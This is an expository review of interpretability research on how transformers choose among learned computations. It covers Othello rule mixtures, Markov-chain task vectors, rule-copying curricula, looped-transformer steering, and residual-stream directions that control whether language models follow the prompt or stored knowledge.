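To test whether the model represents the boards of the two games separately, Chawla and colleagues trained a board probe for each game and used the probe's directions to edit the model's internal board. Probes from one game could edit the board during the other almost as effectively as probes trained on that game, so the model evidently uses most of the same board representation in both games.

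The Iago mixture gave an even closer match. A single rotation, which worked across several layers, turned the internal vectors for Classic into those for Iago. Applying it in any of layers 1 to 7 of a Classic run made the model predict moves in Iago's vocabulary nearly as well as it normally does. Applying it after layer 8 worked for the first predictions but became less effective as the game went on. No later layers remain to compute with the rotated vectors, so the rotation can only change the vocabulary of a prediction the model has already made.

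This casts some doubt on the low figures from mOthello. A probe trained on one language and applied directly to another will fail if the model represents the second board as a rotated copy of the first, so 53% accuracy does not prove that the model kept two unrelated boards. Hua and colleagues saw a simple case of this. Some of their probes predicted the board almost perfectly but with every colour reversed, and they counted those boards as aligned. However, the mOthello languages used separate tokens, while Iago reuses Classic's, so the two experiments may differ in more than the method.

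The shared board representation differs slightly but systematically between Classic and NoMidFlip. Chawla and colleagues calculated how often each square's state differs between the two games after an ambiguous sequence, and compared this with the distance between the two probes' directions for that square. The frequency of differences accounted for 35% of the variation in distance at layer 5, 73% at layer 6 and 95% at layer 8. Directions for "empty" were almost identical in the two games, as expected, because a filled square never becomes empty again in either. The model appears to use extra capacity only for squares where the rules lead to different results.

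### A path through layers 4 and 5

To find out where the model identifies which game is being played, Chawla and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the weight of Classic, calculated from Bayes' theorem. They compared these probes with a baseline probe given only the moves and the turn on which each occurred. The layer probes did no better than the baseline in layers 1 to 4, but from layer 5 onwards they came within about 0.1 of the correct weight.

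The probes at layers 5 and 6 also reacted most reliably to a move that is legal under only one set of rules. When an ambiguous game continued with a move that only Classic allows, their estimated chance of NoMidFlip fell towards zero. The reaction weakened in longer games.

Steering also pointed to layer 5. Adding a vector that points from Classic towards NoMidFlip at that layer made moves consistent with NoMidFlip more likely, while adding it at other layers had little effect. The weak effect in early layers is weak evidence on its own, because probes there had found nothing beyond the baseline, and steering along an uninformative direction would not be expected to work. The weak effect in later layers is more interesting, because game identity is still readable there. The model has apparently already used that information by then.

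These tests concern whole layers, but the revised study identifies individual components. The MLP in layer 4 writes a signal on the squares where the two games disagree, and the signal's correlation with the disagreement is 0.975. Head 5 of layer 5 passes this signal on to the MLP in the same layer. This order fits the architecture, because an attention head must carry a signal from an earlier move to the position where the model predicts the next move.

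The layer-4 MLP writes the signal, but a probe at layer 4 estimates which game is being played no better than the baseline. These results are compatible because the signal only marks disputed squares. To estimate the game from those marks, the model must also take account of the moves that followed, which it may do in layer 5.

Ablating these components had much larger effects than ablating the rest. On the measure of how well the model tells the games apart, removing the layer-4 MLP had an effect of −3.97 and removing head 5 had an effect of −1.77. The next most important head had an effect of only −0.17, about a tenth of head 5's. The early component matters most, as expected of a short path.

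To test whether the path can also control the choice, Chawla and colleagues steered the model on sequences they had not used to find the path. Without steering, Classic's share of the prediction was 0.48. Steering towards Classic raised it to 0.68, and steering towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 0.01. Steering a control head in the same way left the share at its baseline.

### A different arrangement for DelFlank

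In the Classic–DelFlank model, ambiguity disappears almost at once. DelFlank has looser rules about where a player may move, and it keeps reopening squares by deleting discs. If DelFlank allowed 24 moves on each turn and Classic allowed 8, each move that fits both games would triple the odds of Classic over DelFlank, and after five such moves the odds would be 243 to 1.

Out of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to be still legal under Classic at move 5, about 19 at move 10 and at most one after move 12. A long sequence that fits both games could come from either, but almost none in the model's training data come from DelFlank, so its best policy is to predict as if the game were Classic.

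On sequences that fit both games, probes at layer 5 recovered the Classic board with about 99% accuracy. DelFlank probes, which work well on ordinary DelFlank games, recovered only 67% of the DelFlank board. The model seems to default to the Classic rules on these sequences and largely stop tracking the DelFlank board.

Steering towards DelFlank at layers 2 and 3 produced about 75% of the largest possible improvement in the score for DelFlank moves early in the game, and about 30% by move 30. It had essentially no effect at layer 5, where steering worked for NoMidFlip.

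Steering at early layers changed the model's board representation as well as its output. Steering at layer 1 raised the accuracy of the DelFlank board at layer 5 from 67.1% to 77.4%, and steering at layer 2 raised it to 75.8%. In the NoMidFlip model, steering at layer 5 changed the predicted moves but barely changed the NoMidFlip board in later layers, even on the disputed squares.

Chawla and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of two mechanisms. With NoMidFlip, the model carries information about both boards through the early layers, and layer 5 adjusts how much each board affects the answer, which they call reweighting. Reweighting does not change the boards themselves, which is why the moves change but the board probes do not. With DelFlank, the model selects a game early and builds its board accordingly. An intervention works only before this selection, and it then affects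 everything built afterwards.

The division makes sense given what helps prediction in each mixture. Classic and NoMidFlip can remain equally plausible for many moves, so a model that discarded one board would predict badly. A DelFlank board is almost never worth keeping once a few moves have fitted Classic. But DelFlank differs from Classic in its starting position, its test for legal moves and its treatment of trapped discs, and its ambiguous sequences are also much rarer in training. It is impossible to tell from these two mixtures alone which difference causes the early commitment. A mixture that kept NoMidFlip's rules but made one game much rarer would help to separate them, but Chawla and colleagues tested only equal mixtures.

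The early commitment is also incomplete. Even after successful steering, the DelFlank board is wrong on more than a fifth of the squares. Steering may select DelFlank without restoring information that the model failed to gather at earlier moves, or one added vector may be too crude to select DelFlank fully.

### How localised is the choice?

The Classic–NoMidFlip result passes several checks that a localisation claim should face. Intervening on the path works in both directions and on new sequences, and it has a much larger effect than intervening on other heads.

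But layers 1 to 3 already carry about 19% of the signal, so a smaller, more gradual process comes before the large contribution at layer 4. The path might sharpen partial evidence from the early layers, or those layers might contribute to the answer by a separate route. In either case, the model starts to distinguish the games before layer 4.

Steering also had a much stronger effect towards NoMidFlip than towards Classic. Steering towards Classic slightly more than doubled the odds of Classic over NoMidFlip, while steering the other way cut those odds roughly ninetyfold. If the path were a complete two-way switch, setting it to Classic should have brought Classic's share close to 1, but the share reached only 0.68. Other components may still supply evidence for NoMidFlip, or the steering vector may capture only one of the two settings well, in which case the limit comes from the intervention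 rather than the path.

Ablation lowered the total probability on legal moves only from 99.9% to 96.4%, but it raised the probability on moves belonging to the wrong game about a hundredfold. The ablated model still plays competently by a rough comparison with the intact single-game model that Cao and colleagues tested, which gives illegal moves up to 7.1% of the probability late in the game.

This selectivity supports the claim of localisation, since the model kept its general ability to play but lost much of its ability to keep the games apart. It also limits the claim, because a hundredfold rise must have started from a probability below 1%, and most of the model's play evidently does not depend on this path at all. The path has little to select where the games agree. Measuring only the share of legal moves would have suggested that the ablated parts hardly mattered.

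If probes from either game can edit the board almost equally well, the reweighting account also leaves it unclear how the model keeps two different boards apart on an ambiguous sequence. The small differences in direction on disputed squares may be part of the answer. Chawla and colleagues consider this unresolved and suggest that linear methods may be missing a non-linear mechanism. The path they identify shows more clearly where the information about the game travels than how later layers use it to favour one board.

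The DelFlank results also show that the location of the routing depends on what the model has to choose between, and probably on how long both options stay plausible. The two mixed models have the same architecture and differ only in their second game, yet the layers where steering works do not overlap. This kind of transformer therefore does not always develop a general-purpose routing layer at layer 5. None of the models had to choose among three or more games, so it is unclear whether one path could serve several choices or each pair of games would need its own.

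Chawla and colleagues tested one architecture and trained each model from a single random seed. A second run might use a different head in the same layer, which would matter little, because the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training and their numbering is arbitrary. It would matter more if the path formed in other layers or if the same work were spread over many heads.

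## Small transformers that choose among learned computations

Simpler tasks than Othello make it easier to see how later layers act on information about the context. In a two-layer transformer, researchers can test nearly every connection, and if each possible strategy has an exact formula, they can tell which one the network uses. In such experiments, they have found two ways that a transformer can select a computation. Attention can give an MLP a vector that identifies the task, or it can read from a different position.

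### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random process that moves between states, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. A table of these transition probabilities describes the chain completely. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) drew K random tables for chains with ten states and trained two-layer transformers on sequences of up to 256 states. Each sequence came from one of the K chains, and no label identified which one.

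A network can memorise the K tables and identify which one applies, or it can learn a general procedure that works for any chain. Either approach can use one-point statistics, which count how often each state occurs, or two-point statistics, which count how often one state follows another.

| | One-point statistics | Two-point statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Generalise | Predict each state by how often it has occurred | Predict each state by how often it has followed the current state |
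| Memorise | Identify the chain by how often each state occurs, then use its stored table | Identify the chain by its transitions, then use its stored table |

Suppose the current state is 3, which has occurred 20 times before, and 7 followed it 9 of those times. The two-point general procedure adds 1 to the count for each of the ten possible next states, to allow for small samples. It therefore gives 7 a probability of (9 + 1)/(20 + 10), or 33%. If 7 makes up 40 of the 200 states so far, the one-point version gives it a probability of (40 + 1)/(200 + 10), or about 20%, whatever the current state is.

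The memorising strategies use Bayes' theorem to weight the stored tables. With two-point statistics, and leaving out a factor for the first state, the weight of chain *k* is

$$P(k \mid s) \propto \prod_{i} T^{(k)}(s_{i-1} \to s_i)$$

where $T^{(k)}$ is the table of that chain. The ideal Othello predictor weights its two games in much the same way. If two chains remain plausible, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their tables give the step from 3 to 7 probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the prediction is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%.

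Memorising helps because it takes less evidence to recognise a known chain than to estimate the table of an unknown one. With 128 chains, the ideal two-point memoriser came close to its best performance after about 100 states, while the two-point general procedure needed about 10,000 to perform comparably.

### A task vector that an MLP reads

To find out how the networks carry out these strategies, Gibson and colleagues mean-ablated one connection at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the connections that mattered most and then ablated the rest together. After small adjustments, the remaining circuits preserved much of the networks' performance.

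In a network that memorises with two-point statistics, the first attention layer reads the previous state, so that each position holds a pair of neighbouring states. The first MLP converts each pair into a vector *λ*. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, giving similar weight to every position, and the second MLP combines the average with the current state to predict the next one:

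$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

Here $\varphi_n$ is the average, *ψ* is the computation in the second MLP and $\hat{\pi}_n$ is the prediction. Gibson and colleagues call $\varphi_n$ the task vector and describe this structure as encoder, pool and decoder.

The first MLP is essential because the average would otherwise lose the order of the states. If the vector for a pair were the sum of one vector for each state, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs. The repeating patterns AABB and ABAB contain A and B equally often, so they would produce nearly the same task vector despite their different transitions. A non-linear MLP can avoid this by giving the pair AB a vector that isn't the sum of a vector for A and a vector for B.

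Activation patching shows that the task vector controls the choice of chain. The researchers ran a network on a sequence from chain A, but replaced the second attention layer's output with its output from a chain B sequence. The network then predicted from B's table, using the current state from the A sequence. If the A sequence ended in 3, for example, the prediction followed B's probabilities for what comes after 3. The task vector had selected B's table, and the second MLP had applied it to the state from the A sequence.

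This test avoids some of the problems with artificial interventions, because the network produces the inserted vector in normal use and a 3 also occurs in ordinary sequences from chain B. A similar patch had a similar effect in networks that identify the chain from one-point statistics.

The task vector seems to represent the identity of the chain rather than a summary of the sequence. Linear decoders recovered the weights of the K chains from it better than they recovered the transition frequencies. During training, its information about the chain also rose towards the maximum, which is 6 bits for 64 chains.

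The selection is clearly localised in these networks, though their architecture makes that almost inevitable. Only attention moves information between positions, and the first attention layer attends to little beyond the previous state, so evidence from the whole sequence can reach the prediction only through the second attention layer. A deeper network could gather the same evidence across several layers. Gibson and colleagues note that earlier research had found task vectors in language models, but not the circuit that builds them.

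### Why few chains favour memorising

All the networks begin by predicting from how often each state has occurred. With fewer than about 94 chains, they then start to memorise, first using one-point statistics and gradually two-point statistics. With more chains, they abruptly develop the two-point general procedure instead.

That procedure uses a circuit called a statistical induction head. The first attention layer copies each state into the position after it. The second layer reads from the positions where the copied state matches the current one. If the current state is 3, it reads every position just after a 3, and the average of the states there shows what usually follows. The positions it reads depend on the current state, but the procedure is the same for every chain, so the network doesn't need to identify which chain it is seeing.

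Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold as a race between the two circuits. Memorising takes longer as the number of chains grows, while the induction head takes about the same time to form regardless. They describe the race with a weighted mixture:

$$\hat{\pi} \approx \vartheta\, \hat{\pi}_a + (1 - \vartheta)\, \hat{\pi}_b$$

Training shifts the weight *ϑ* towards whichever circuit currently predicts better. It also improves each circuit in proportion to its weight, so at *ϑ* = 0.9, circuit *a*'s training signal is scaled nine times as much as circuit *b*'s. A circuit with an early lead can therefore come to dominate even if the other would have ended up more accurate.

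Two experiments support this account. Slowing the formation of the induction head, without changing the network's architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second MLP the true identity of the chain made memorising faster and raised the threshold about tenfold. Of 64 networks trained on the same 94 chains from different starting weights, some developed the general procedure early and others had not developed it by the end of the experiment. Close to the threshold, chance therefore determines whether a network has a component that selects a chain.

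A network trained on more than 94 chains but fewer than about 7,000 first learns the general procedure, then eventually replaces it with memorised tables, which predict the training sequences better. Above the upper limit, it should keep generalising indefinitely. Fitting a curve to the time memorising takes gives the estimate of 7,000, while extrapolating from the share of chains memorised gives about 5,000.

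The upper limit seems to depend more on storing and retrieving the tables than on recognising the chain. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing a hidden layer from the second MLP cut the limit by a factor of ten, while changing the depth of the first MLP made little difference.

The simplified circuit could also learn to generalise if it saw enough chains and its task vector had about 100 dimensions, one for each possible transition. The vector could then encode the transition frequencies, and the second MLP could use them to make the prediction without any stored tables. Finding a task vector is therefore not enough to show that a network is choosing among memorised rules, unless we also know what the vector encodes.

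### Copying the first symbol or the last

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, studied a choice between only two rules. Each prompt contains four strings of five symbols, each followed by its label, and then a fifth string without one. In some prompts each label is the first symbol of its string, and in others it is the last. Only the labelled examples indicate which rule applies. If "hmrta" has the label "h" and the next three examples follow the same rule, the correct label for "kdoze" is "k".

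The researchers trained two-layer transformers with one of two curricula. The balanced curriculum used both rules equally often throughout. The imbalanced curriculum began with 90% copy-last prompts and gradually moved to an even mixture. All 100 networks trained with the imbalanced curriculum learned to apply both rules to new prompts with at least 90% accuracy, but only 22 of the 100 trained with the balanced one did. The other 78 mostly ended up guessing between the first and last symbols. The circuit comparisons cover only the networks that succeeded.

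Mean ablation of the second attention layer had very different effects in the two groups. In the balanced networks, accuracy fell to 51.9% on copy-first prompts and 42.9% on copy-last prompts, roughly what guessing between the two symbols would give. The networks could apparently still copy the first or last symbol but had lost the information about which to choose. These accuracies are averages over several networks, however, so some networks may always have copied the first symbol and others the last.

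In the imbalanced networks, accuracy on copy-first prompts dropped to 2.06%, while accuracy on copy-last prompts stayed at 99.1%. Bruijns and colleagues take this as a first sign of separate circuits for the two rules. But a network that ignored the examples and always copied the last symbol would get almost the same scores, because the symbols come at random from a set of 50, so the first and last match in 2% of strings. These networks may therefore have learned copy-last as a default early in training, with the second attention layer overriding it when the examples follow the copy-first rule.

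### Patching queries, keys and values

In attention, the position that reads produces a query, and every position it could read from produces a key. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more weight that key's position receives. Patching queries, keys and values separately can show whether a rule changes where a head reads or what information it reads there.

Bruijns and colleagues paired each prompt with a corrupted version that had the same strings but labels from the other rule. For example, the label for "Hmrta" changed from "h" to "a". This cut accuracy on the original answer from more than 98% to less than 4%. They then restored one input at a time in the second layer, using its activations from the original prompt, and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back. In the table, "feed-forward" refers to the MLP.

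| Restored in the second layer | Balanced, copy-first | Balanced, copy-last | Imbalanced, copy-first | Imbalanced, copy-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Keys | 99.8% | 99.3% | 81.2% | 39.0% |
| Values | 0.7% | 0.5% | 19.7% | 19.3% |
| Keys and values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Input to the feed-forward part | 0.2% | 0.1% | 54.9% | 89.3% |

In the balanced networks, restoring the keys alone recovered almost all the accuracy for both rules. The rule therefore determines where the second attention layer reads, and the content at those positions hardly needs to change. The keys that matter presumably belong to the symbols of the final string. These come after the examples, so the first layer can already have added information about the rule to their vectors.

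This also explains why, in the balanced networks, a linear probe at the position where the network gives its answer could not easily detect which rule applied. Attention had moved a symbol to that position, but the symbol itself does not indicate whether it came from the beginning or the end of the string. The probe worked much better in the later layers of the imbalanced networks.

The imbalanced networks depended mostly on the keys for copy-first and on the feed-forward part for copy-last. Bruijns and colleagues describe these as two partly overlapping pathways. They argue that the second attention layer can solve copy-last but doesn't need to, because the first layer has already passed the last symbol to the feed-forward part. This would explain why restoring the keys and values recovers copy-last completely, even though averaging out the whole attention layer does no damage.

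Restoring the keys and values together points to a more limited separation. Accuracy recovered fully, even though the answer position still carried everything it had received from the first layer in the corrupted run. Any information about the wrong rule that reached it directly from that layer had no effect. In both groups, the choice of rule therefore seems to pass through the second attention layer. The input to the feed-forward part already includes that attention layer's output, so the high recovery from restoring this input for copy-last doesn't show that the choice took another route. In the imbalanced networks, the rules may differ mainly in how the network carries them out.

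The division also varied widely between networks. For copy-last in the imbalanced group, the recovery from restoring the keys averaged 39%, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Training with the same curriculum evidently does not determine how much each part contributes.

### How training order affects later changes

The difference affected how the networks behaved when Bruijns and colleagues trained them further to refuse one of the rules, by outputting a special token, and keep applying the other. The balanced networks often refused both rules for a time, while the imbalanced networks rarely refused the one they were meant to keep. Patching showed that refusal relied on the parts that had been important before, which were the keys in the balanced networks and the keys, values and feed-forward part in the imbalanced ones.

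A fixed imbalance also had this effect. Networks trained on a constant 85:15 mixture, in favour of either rule, learned both rules and refused more selectively, although the researchers trained only five networks for each mixture.

A second experiment trained four-layer networks on short descriptions of people with conditional rules, such as one requiring anyone called Alice to be a builder. For some networks, sentences that broke the rules were equally common throughout training. For others, they were rare at first and common later. Both groups were then trained further on sentences that followed the rules. The networks that saw few violations at first relied more on first-layer attention to the word that triggered a rule, while those that saw a constant share spread the computation more evenly over the layers. Starting with many violations and reducing them led to poorer rule-following,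 so the order mattered, unlike in the copying task, where either rule could come first.

These findings matter for the Othello results because Chawla and colleagues trained only on even mixtures. Introducing one game before the other might have produced a different path, even with the same rules and architecture.

### Steering a looped transformer

A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same layers several times. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested whether each loop must perform the same operation because the weights do not change. They used walks on a graph of ten nodes, each of which points to one node. The prompt lists the connections, a starting node and a number of steps, and the network has to name the node where the walk ends.

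The main networks repeated a block of two layers six times and were trained only on the final answer. To complete eight steps in six loops, they had to advance more than one step in some loops. In one network, the most common prediction advanced two steps in each of the second and third loops and one step in each of the next three. Some networks with eight loops advanced one step per loop, while others advanced two steps per loop and stopped once they reached the answer.

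The weights are the same in every loop, so these differences must come from the vectors that enter it. Wu and colleagues froze the block *F* and trained a linear map *J* to change those vectors just before an extra loop:

$$h_{t+1} = F(J(h_t))$$

The map works on each token separately, so the frozen block still has to combine information from different parts of the prompt to follow the graph. Wu and colleagues trained one version of *J* to make the extra loop advance one step from the eight-step answer, and another to make it advance two steps.

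Both versions worked on graphs that were not used to train the network or the maps. In the main example, an extra loop without *J* advanced exactly one step in 48.2% of cases. The one-step map raised this to 99.6%, and the two-step map produced the two-step answer in 98.2% of cases. The same frozen weights can therefore perform either operation, depending on the vectors they receive.

The researchers trained the map *J* themselves, so their experiments show that it can select a computation in these networks, but not that the networks normally select computations this way. The networks' progress also varies between loops without any added map, but the experiments do not show that this variation has the same cause.

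*J* seems to depend on operations the network has already learned. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of networks, each pair from the same starting weights. One network in each pair was trained only on the final answer, and the other on every intermediate step. With a one-step map, the networks trained on every step were always correct, while those trained only on the answer reached 66.5%. With a two-step map, the networks trained on every step reached only 13.2%, compared with 50.5% for those trained only on the answer. If the map simply added a new operation, there would be no obvious reason for its accuracy to depend so strongly on how the frozen network had learned. A different kind of map might still succeed where this one failed.

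The control also breaks down with repeated use. Applying the one-step map in two successive loops gave the correct answer in 93.6% of cases. Accuracy fell to 56.3% by the third loop and was about 10% after eight loops that mixed one-step and two-step maps.

### Swapping attention patterns

To find out how *J* has its effect, Wu and colleagues tested where attention heads attend separately from what they copy. Suppose a head attends to a sentence saying that Carol passes a letter to David in one prompt, and to a sentence saying that Alice passes it to Bob in a second prompt, which also says that Carol passes the letter to Emma. Inserting the head's entire output from the first run into the second should change the answer from Bob to David. Inserting only its attention pattern should make the head attend to the sentence about Carol but still copy content from the second prompt, so the answer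 should become Emma.

In symbols, if *α* is the attention pattern and *V* the values, the two patches are

$$z_{\text{output}} = \alpha_1 V_1, \qquad z_{\text{pattern}} = \alpha_1 V_2$$

In the graph networks, copying the output produced the "David" answer in 80.9% of cases, and copying the pattern produced the "Emma" answer in 77.8%. The pattern evidently determines which connection the head retrieves, regardless of its content.

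Wu and colleagues then swapped patterns between the one-step and two-step versions of the extra loop, on the same graph. They replaced the patterns of all four second-layer heads and kept each run's values. Inserting the two-step patterns into the one-step run raised the share of two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%.

These figures are averages over three networks, which the researchers chose because their predictions advanced by both one and two steps in normal use. In the network they studied first, the swaps produced only 45.4% two-step answers and 60.9% one-step answers. Attention patterns account for much of the effect in all three networks, but other differences between the runs must also contribute to it.

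It is also not entirely clear from the swaps what the patterns carry. Because both runs use the same graph, the two-step pattern may point directly to the connection that contains the two-step answer. Inserting it would then transfer the result of a finished computation rather than an instruction to advance two steps. Swapping one-step and two-step patterns between different graphs could help distinguish these possibilities.

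### The same test in a language model

Wu and colleagues repeated some of these tests in Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model. Each prompt described ten people passing a letter in a cycle, and the task was to name who would have it after a given number of steps. They first fine-tuned the model lightly on requests for one to four steps, using four loops. Then they froze the model and trained a map on requests for one to eight steps. They applied this map before the second, third and fourth loops.

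The model answered 251 of 256 eight-step requests correctly with the map and none without it. Wu and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 selected heads in the fourth loop of the run with the map and inserted them into the run without it. This change alone produced 248 correct answers. The reverse swap reduced the score from 251 to zero.

In the control experiments, accuracy stayed at zero when the researchers transferred the selected heads' values without their patterns. It also stayed at zero when they used patterns from 16 other heads in the same layers, from an earlier loop or from an unrelated prompt. The selected heads, which the researchers had chosen on separate data, therefore have a specific role.

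It is less certain that these heads select the computation. The patch applies to the last loop, and by then the steered run has had two loops with the map and may have completed much of the eight-step walk. The heads could just be attending to the name of the person who ends up with the letter. That would fit with the failure of patterns from an unrelated prompt, where the correct name would be in a different place. In that case, the attention patterns would give the model the final answer, and the map would have influenced the computation in earlier loops.

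The researchers also looped all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B on tasks such as repeatedly doubling a number. On requests for five to eight steps, the model reached 89.7% accuracy with a trained map in all eight loops, compared with 28.6% when they removed the map for the last four. This extends the steering result to a larger adapted model, but it does not identify which parts cause the difference in accuracy.

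### Content or position

The Markov-chain networks that memorise with two-point statistics select a table using the content that attention passes on. Their second attention layer spreads its weight over the sequence in much the same way for every chain, and the MLP uses the average of what that layer reads to choose the table. Swapping only the attention patterns between two chains should therefore have little effect. In the balanced copying networks, the rule changes the attention pattern, and the attention layer can output the right symbol without passing information about the rule to later parts of the network.

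This difference may reflect where the information for each task is stored. A memorised transition table is in the network's weights, so attention cannot copy it from the prompt, and an MLP has to retrieve it. The symbol to copy or the next node on a walk is already in the prompt, so changing where attention reads can be enough. This can't be a strict rule, because the imbalanced networks rely heavily on their MLPs for copy-last even though the last symbol is in the prompt.

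The Othello path looks more like the Markov-chain circuit, because its attention head also carries a signal from one MLP to another and the rules of both games are in the weights rather than the prompt. Patching head 5's attention pattern and values separately would show whether the two are similar in more than the order of their components.

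## Following the prompt or stored knowledge

The small networks trained on Markov chains could either retrieve a table from their weights or estimate one from the input sequence. A similar choice arises in language models when a prompt contradicts something they learned in training, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. For example, if a user writes that the capital of France is London and then asks for the capital of France, the model could answer "London" from the prompt or "Paris" from its weights.

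A model should follow the prompt when a fact has changed since training, but rely on its stored knowledge when the prompt contains misinformation, which someone may have planted to mislead it. In work presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, Minder and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream can control which of the two a language model uses.

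### The same question with two instructions

A conflict alone does not determine which answer is correct, so Minder and colleagues added an instruction. One version of the prompt contains the claim about London, an instruction to listen only to the context, and the question, so the correct answer is "London". The other version is identical except that the instruction is to ignore the context, which makes "Paris" correct.

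They measured performance by pair accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model gives the right answer under both instructions. A model that always repeated the prompt would get half of the individual answers right, but its pair accuracy would be zero.

Most of the questions came from BaseFakepedia, a collection of false claims covering 23 kinds of relation. Each claim comes with a paragraph that a language model wrote to support it. In one example, the paragraph describes a Finnish-born artist who moved to Tunisia, and the model being tested has to name his country of citizenship in one word.

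The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model that Meta had trained to follow instructions. It did not do this task reliably, and patching requires a model whose answer depends on the instruction. The researchers therefore fine-tuned only its attention layers on 2,048 examples, which raised its pair accuracy to 95%.

### Searching the attention layers

Minder and colleagues patched only the outputs of whole attention layers, and only at the last token, where the model produces its answer. Even so, 32 layers allow more than four billion combinations, but the number of runs their search needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

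The search runs the model on one prompt of a pair and replaces its attention outputs with those from the other prompt. It starts at the bottom of the network and adds one layer at a time until the other prompt's answer reaches a probability of 88% at some depth. Then it drops layers from the bottom of the range as long as the probability stays that high. It gets these probabilities partway through the network by using the model itself to translate an internal vector into words.

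A later layer sometimes suppresses the new answer again. The search then also patches layers where the answer's probability changes sharply, until the new answer leads the old one by 30 percentage points at the output.

The researchers used three kinds of prompt pair to separate the choice of source from the two answers.

| What differs between the prompts | What the patch should transfer | Attention layers involved in Llama-3.1-8B |
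|---|---|---|
| The instruction | The choice of source | 12 to 16 |
| The question, with an instruction to ignore the context in both | The stored answer | Mainly 13 to 18, and 24 |
| The claim, with an instruction to follow the context in both | The answer in the prompt | 24 and later |

Minder and colleagues also patched the MLPs at the last token. Exchanging the outputs of all the MLPs raised the probability of the other prompt's stored answer to at most 54%, while exchanging just seven attention layers raised it to 86%. MLPs may still be important for storing facts, as they cite evidence that MLPs at earlier tokens retrieve the answer and attention then carries it to the last token.

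### Where the model writes the choice and where it reads it

Patching layers 12 to 16 flipped the answer in both directions. When the researchers patched from the "follow" prompt into the "ignore" prompt, "London" stayed improbable until after layer 24. The patched layers apparently wrote a signal into the residual stream, rather than the word itself, and this signal led later layers to fetch "London".

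The evidence is less clear in the other direction, because layers 13 to 18 also bring in the stored answer. Patching layers 12 to 16 from the "ignore" prompt may therefore transfer part of that answer, "Paris", as well as the choice between the prompt and stored knowledge.

Minder and colleagues could not effectively transfer either the stored answer or the one in the prompt without patching layer 24. When they transferred a stored answer between two questions, the new answer was strongest between layers 17 and 23, but layer 24 then suppressed it. They suggest that this layer loads one of the two answers, depending on the choice that earlier layers have written.

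On this account, the model writes the choice in layers 12 to 16 and reads it at layer 24. The experiments support the first claim more directly than the second. They show that layer 24 helps deliver both answers, but not that it does so by reading the signal from layer 16. If it does read that signal, its heads may attend to different positions depending on the instruction, much as attention in the balanced copying networks depended on the rule. Swapping only layer 24's attention patterns between the two prompts would test this.

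### One number for each source

To find out what layers 12 to 16 pass on, Minder and colleagues trained a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16 by exchanging the coordinate along it between runs. They then removed the instruction from the prompt and set the coordinate by hand, to 6 for the answer in the prompt and −6 for the stored answer.

Steering the fine-tuned model with the same two numbers for every question gave a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for written instructions. Most of the information needed to choose a source therefore fits into one number.

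The direction also worked in models that the researchers had not fine-tuned. With no examples in the prompt, it gave 73% in the original instruct model, well above what written instructions achieved there, but 0% in the base model, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions. With ten examples in the prompt, steering the base model worked better than written instructions and better than steering the fine-tuned instruct model.

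Minder and colleagues attribute the zero to the base model's lack of instruction training, which could prevent it from doing the task at all, so the zero is weak evidence against the direction. The direction was also relatively ineffective in a fine-tuned version of the base model, which is a bigger problem. They suspect that this model's weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which they found the direction.

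The result for the original instruct model suggests that its later layers can already act on the choice, but its earlier layers often fail to derive that choice from a written instruction. A comparison of different versions of Llama-3.1-8B supports this. The distance between the average coordinates under the two instructions had a correlation of 0.908 with pair accuracy, and it was very small in versions that did the task badly. These versions all come from one model family, though, so they are not independent tests.

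The same method found a working direction in Google's Gemma-2 9B and Mistral AI's Mistral-v0.3 7B. The correlations were above 0.87, and the directions again transferred to versions without fine-tuning. The directions have similar effects across models, but their settings are not comparable. The settings were −100 and 150 for Gemma and 5 and −5 for Mistral, because the scale of the activations differs and which end of a direction counts as positive is arbitrary.

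A trained direction can also work by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. That is less likely here because the coordinate already varies with the instruction in normal runs of the models that do the task well, and because replacing the whole residual stream after layer 16 also flips the choice.

### Context heads and memory heads

Minder and colleagues summarise three earlier studies of knowledge conflicts that looked for attention heads promoting either the prompt's answer or the stored one. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) and *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu and colleagues, 2024) found heads by measuring how much they contributed to either answer's score. Intervening on these heads gave only limited control in both directions. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin and colleagues, 2024) used patching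 instead, and controlled the answer effectively by setting selected heads to zero.

Measuring contributions may have given limited control because it can miss a component that acts only through later components. It would miss the refusal gate, for example.

Jin and colleagues described "memory heads", which promote the stored answer, and "context heads", which promote the answer in the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) disputes a strict division. It reports that some heads contribute to both answers at once and argues that standard training encourages such heads to form. It also introduces a method that steers a model towards either source by running it twice, without fine-tuning.

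The division may also depend on the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses the ParaConflict benchmark and summarises findings from the research that introduced it. Context heads and memory heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and the effects of several interventions do not necessarily add up. A head's label may therefore describe its behaviour on one set of prompts rather than a fixed function.

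A separate signal for the choice could explain some of this. If a head in layer 24 loads whichever answer the signal selects, it would look like a context head under one instruction and a memory head under the other. The signal would be stable even though the heads responding to it change roles. This does not explain heads that promote both answers at once, and nobody has shown that the heads that switch roles read the direction that Minder and colleagues found.

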